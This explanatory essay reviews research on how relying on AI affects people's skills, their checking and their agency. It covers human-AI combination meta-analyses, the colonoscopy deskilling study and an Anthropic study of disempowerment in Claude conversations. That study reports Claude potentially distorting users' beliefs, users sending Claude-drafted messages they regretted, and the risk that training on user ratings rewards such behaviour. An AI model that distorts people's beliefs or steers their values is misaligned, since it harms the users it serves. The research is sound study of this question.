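Relying on a machine can change people in several ways. A driver who always follows her satnav may lose the skill of finding her own way. She may also stop checking its directions against the road signs, and turn into a closed road. If she lets an app decide where she spends her holidays, she may stop forming aims of her own, which damages agency most directly. These effects can occur separately, since a driver with no sense of direction can still read a road sign and decide that she wants to go to the sea.

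### Adding a person to a better system

Many experiments compare how well people do a task alone, how well an AI system does it alone, and how well people do it with the system's help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

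g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual results are spread. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

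| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

The average loss might look like evidence that people stop thinking and follow the machine. But anyone who accepted every answer from a better program would score exactly as well as the program. The people judging hotel reviews scored lower because they overruled it too often in the wrong places. If they overruled it on 20 reviews in 100, for example, they must have corrected 8 of its mistakes and spoiled 12 of its right answers:

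73 + 8 − 12 = 69.

They were still using their own judgement, and it made the results worse. This is awkward for those who want to keep people in charge, because an employer who cared only about accuracy would take the person out of such a task. As AI systems improve, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews rather than the birds. An employer may still want somebody who can answer for the decision, even if she adds nothing to its accuracy.

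In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) that covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the earlier studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone). The pattern has therefore held despite a large change in the technology.

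The update also relied on AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI model from another family check more. They caution that the two models might make similar mistakes.

### Learning when to trust it

The experiments may make people look worse than they are. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis to see what participants had been able to learn. In a typical study, they had one session of about 30 problems, with no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

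Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each problem. In those conditions, people working with AI slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback they did worse (g = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people find out that it was wrong.

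These estimates are very uncertain, and both averages could be zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. If they are right about feedback, people should find it easiest to keep their judgement where they soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters do, and hardest where they learn it much later, as in pension policy.

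AI seems to raise students' marks a great deal. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, by Zhang, pooled 52 studies of generative AI in education and found an average effect of g = 1.19 on achievement. If marks follow a bell curve, this would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 88th percentile. But the effect varied widely between studies, and a mark earned with AI may not show what a student can do without it.

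In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested that difference with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Other students practised with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. They did 127 per cent better on the practice problems, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

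The first group failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they had, which matters for professions that will recruit people who have used AI since school. But the same experiment suggests that changing the chatbot's design can prevent most of the harm. Professional Go players have even improved by studying with AI. They are not allowed to consult a program during a game, so they had a strong reason to learn from it beforehand.

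### Endoscopists on days without AI

Experiments of an hour or so cannot show how daily use of AI affects professionals. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using a program that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that turned the program on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

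The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before they had the program, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when the program was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

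The study has a serious weakness, because other things changed when the program arrived. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out to Science Media Centre España that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. So the doctors may not have been much busier overall, but they were probably seeing different patients.

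A change in the patients would also explain why, even with the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it. If the later patients had fewer growths to find, detection rates would fall with or without the program. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. They also lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors had become less careful.

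Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. That could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, found per examination did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues offer a different reading of the 25.3 per cent. Earlier trials found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, but the doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working unaided. If so, some of the benefit only made up for what the doctors had lost.

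If AI did cause the fall, it is more plausible that the doctors searched less carefully, having got used to a program that would alert them, than that they lost a skill. Someone with 27 years of practice is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, and Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A hospital might be able to correct a lapse of attention much faster than it could restore a lost skill, but nobody has shown how. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

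### What people hand over to Claude

A person's agency depends less on her skill and attention than on whether she still decides what she wants. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that people hand over their beliefs, values and decisions to Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and a third, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

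On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, she might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she would not have done so herself. Or she might be short of time and let it write a public comment that misstates her position.

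By this definition, people can lose a skill without losing power. Sailors who use GPS no longer need to navigate by the stars, but they can still go where they want. Losing a skill matters if it affects how accurately people see their situation, what they value, or whether they can act on those values.

A researcher reading one conversation usually cannot tell what the user's real values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when a user repeatedly asks Claude who is right in a quarrel and accepts the verdict. They had Claude models rate this potential in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, on a scale from "none" to "severe".

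Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

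In a smaller share of conversations, 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in a way they appeared to regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, though a person whose values had shifted might never notice or mention it.

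Severe cases are so rare that small rating errors can greatly change their estimated frequency. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would amount to 0.05 per cent of conversations, about two thirds of the reported 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. The figures could also be too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

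Anthropic has a commercial reason to find that its product does little harm, and a Claude model may fail to detect faults it shares with the model it is rating. The company did publish some unwelcome results. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave conversations with that potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models on such ratings could encourage disempowering behaviour. The rise is hard to interpret because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues also published their instructions to the rating models so that others can repeat the study on rival chatbots.

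The study doesn't compare these users with people who don't use AI. People took moral advice from friends, priests and horoscopes long before Claude, and some of them regretted it. People can also hand over an action while still choosing the aim. A man who asks Claude to write a message ending his relationship has still decided to end it. The conversations show that some people ask a chatbot what they should want, but they don't show whether chatbots have made people less able to decide for themselves.

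### What experts expected

In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassed 540 technologists, researchers, business leaders and activists on whether AI systems would by 2035 be "designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes (Anderson and Rainie, 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*).

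The Pew Research Center warns that the canvassing was unscientific and that the figures represent only the respondents. The question was also about how companies would design their products, so someone could answer yes and still expect people to stop using the controls. Paul Jones, an information scientist, made that point about search engines, where people can override the default settings but mostly don't. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the better question was which humans would be in control.

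Elon's researchers returned to the subject in *Expert Views on the Impact of AI* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025). A survey of 1,005 American adults accompanied the report. The Center Square's *Elon poll* reports that more than half expected AI to do more harm than good to a range of human capacities over the next ten years, including people's sense of individual agency. Such surveys record people's fears and are poor evidence of how relying on AI affects them.

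### From individuals to institutions

The evidence that people check less when they rely on AI is stronger than the evidence that they lose skills, and nobody has yet shown that they stop forming their own aims. Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals. An institution can make up for their lapses, as a hospital does when a second doctor reviews a scan. But at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code that people reviewed fell across the whole organisation. This was mostly because managers decided to produce more, and the reviewers may have been as careful as before.

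Institutions can also get worse at deciding while everyone in them gets better. Suppose each of five committee members is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right with a probability of

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose all five follow the same AI system, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Each member is now right more often, but the committee's accuracy has fallen from 84 per cent to 80, because its members all make the same mistakes.

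There is some evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but reliable loss of variety across users. The studies covered work such as stories and designs rather than votes, so they do not show that committees are already deciding worse. A much more accurate system would also make up for the loss of independence. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, the committee would do better by following it, though its members would then have little to contribute.

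### Testing whole organisations

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. That would deal with most objections to their own study. A decisive test of whether people give control away would have to last for years and include whole organisations, such as hospital departments, planning offices and town councils. Researchers would randomly choose which organisations received a capable AI system at once and which waited three years, so a change like the suspension of Poland's screening programme would affect both groups.

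Several times a year, staff in both groups would work without AI on cases whose answers the researchers knew. If those who normally used AI did worse, the researchers would have them work without it for a few months to see whether their performance recovered. The researchers would also plant mistakes in the AI's output to measure how well staff checked it, much as airports test X-ray screeners.

Finding out whether people still formed their own aims would be harder. Councillors could agree that the system might try to influence them, then write down their priorities before the study began. Some councils would get a version that leaned towards saving money, and others one that leaned towards helping poor districts. People may change their minds for good reasons, so further councils would hear the same arguments from a human adviser. If councillors moved much further towards the AI system's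 preference than towards the adviser's, they would probably be taking some of their aims from the system.

At the end, with the system switched off, every council would have to plan a large change that the system had advised against. If the councils that had used AI for three years could do this about as well as the others, they would have kept the ability to change course. If most of them could not, even with several months to prepare, Kulveit and colleagues would have evidence that the councils as institutions had come to rely on AI.
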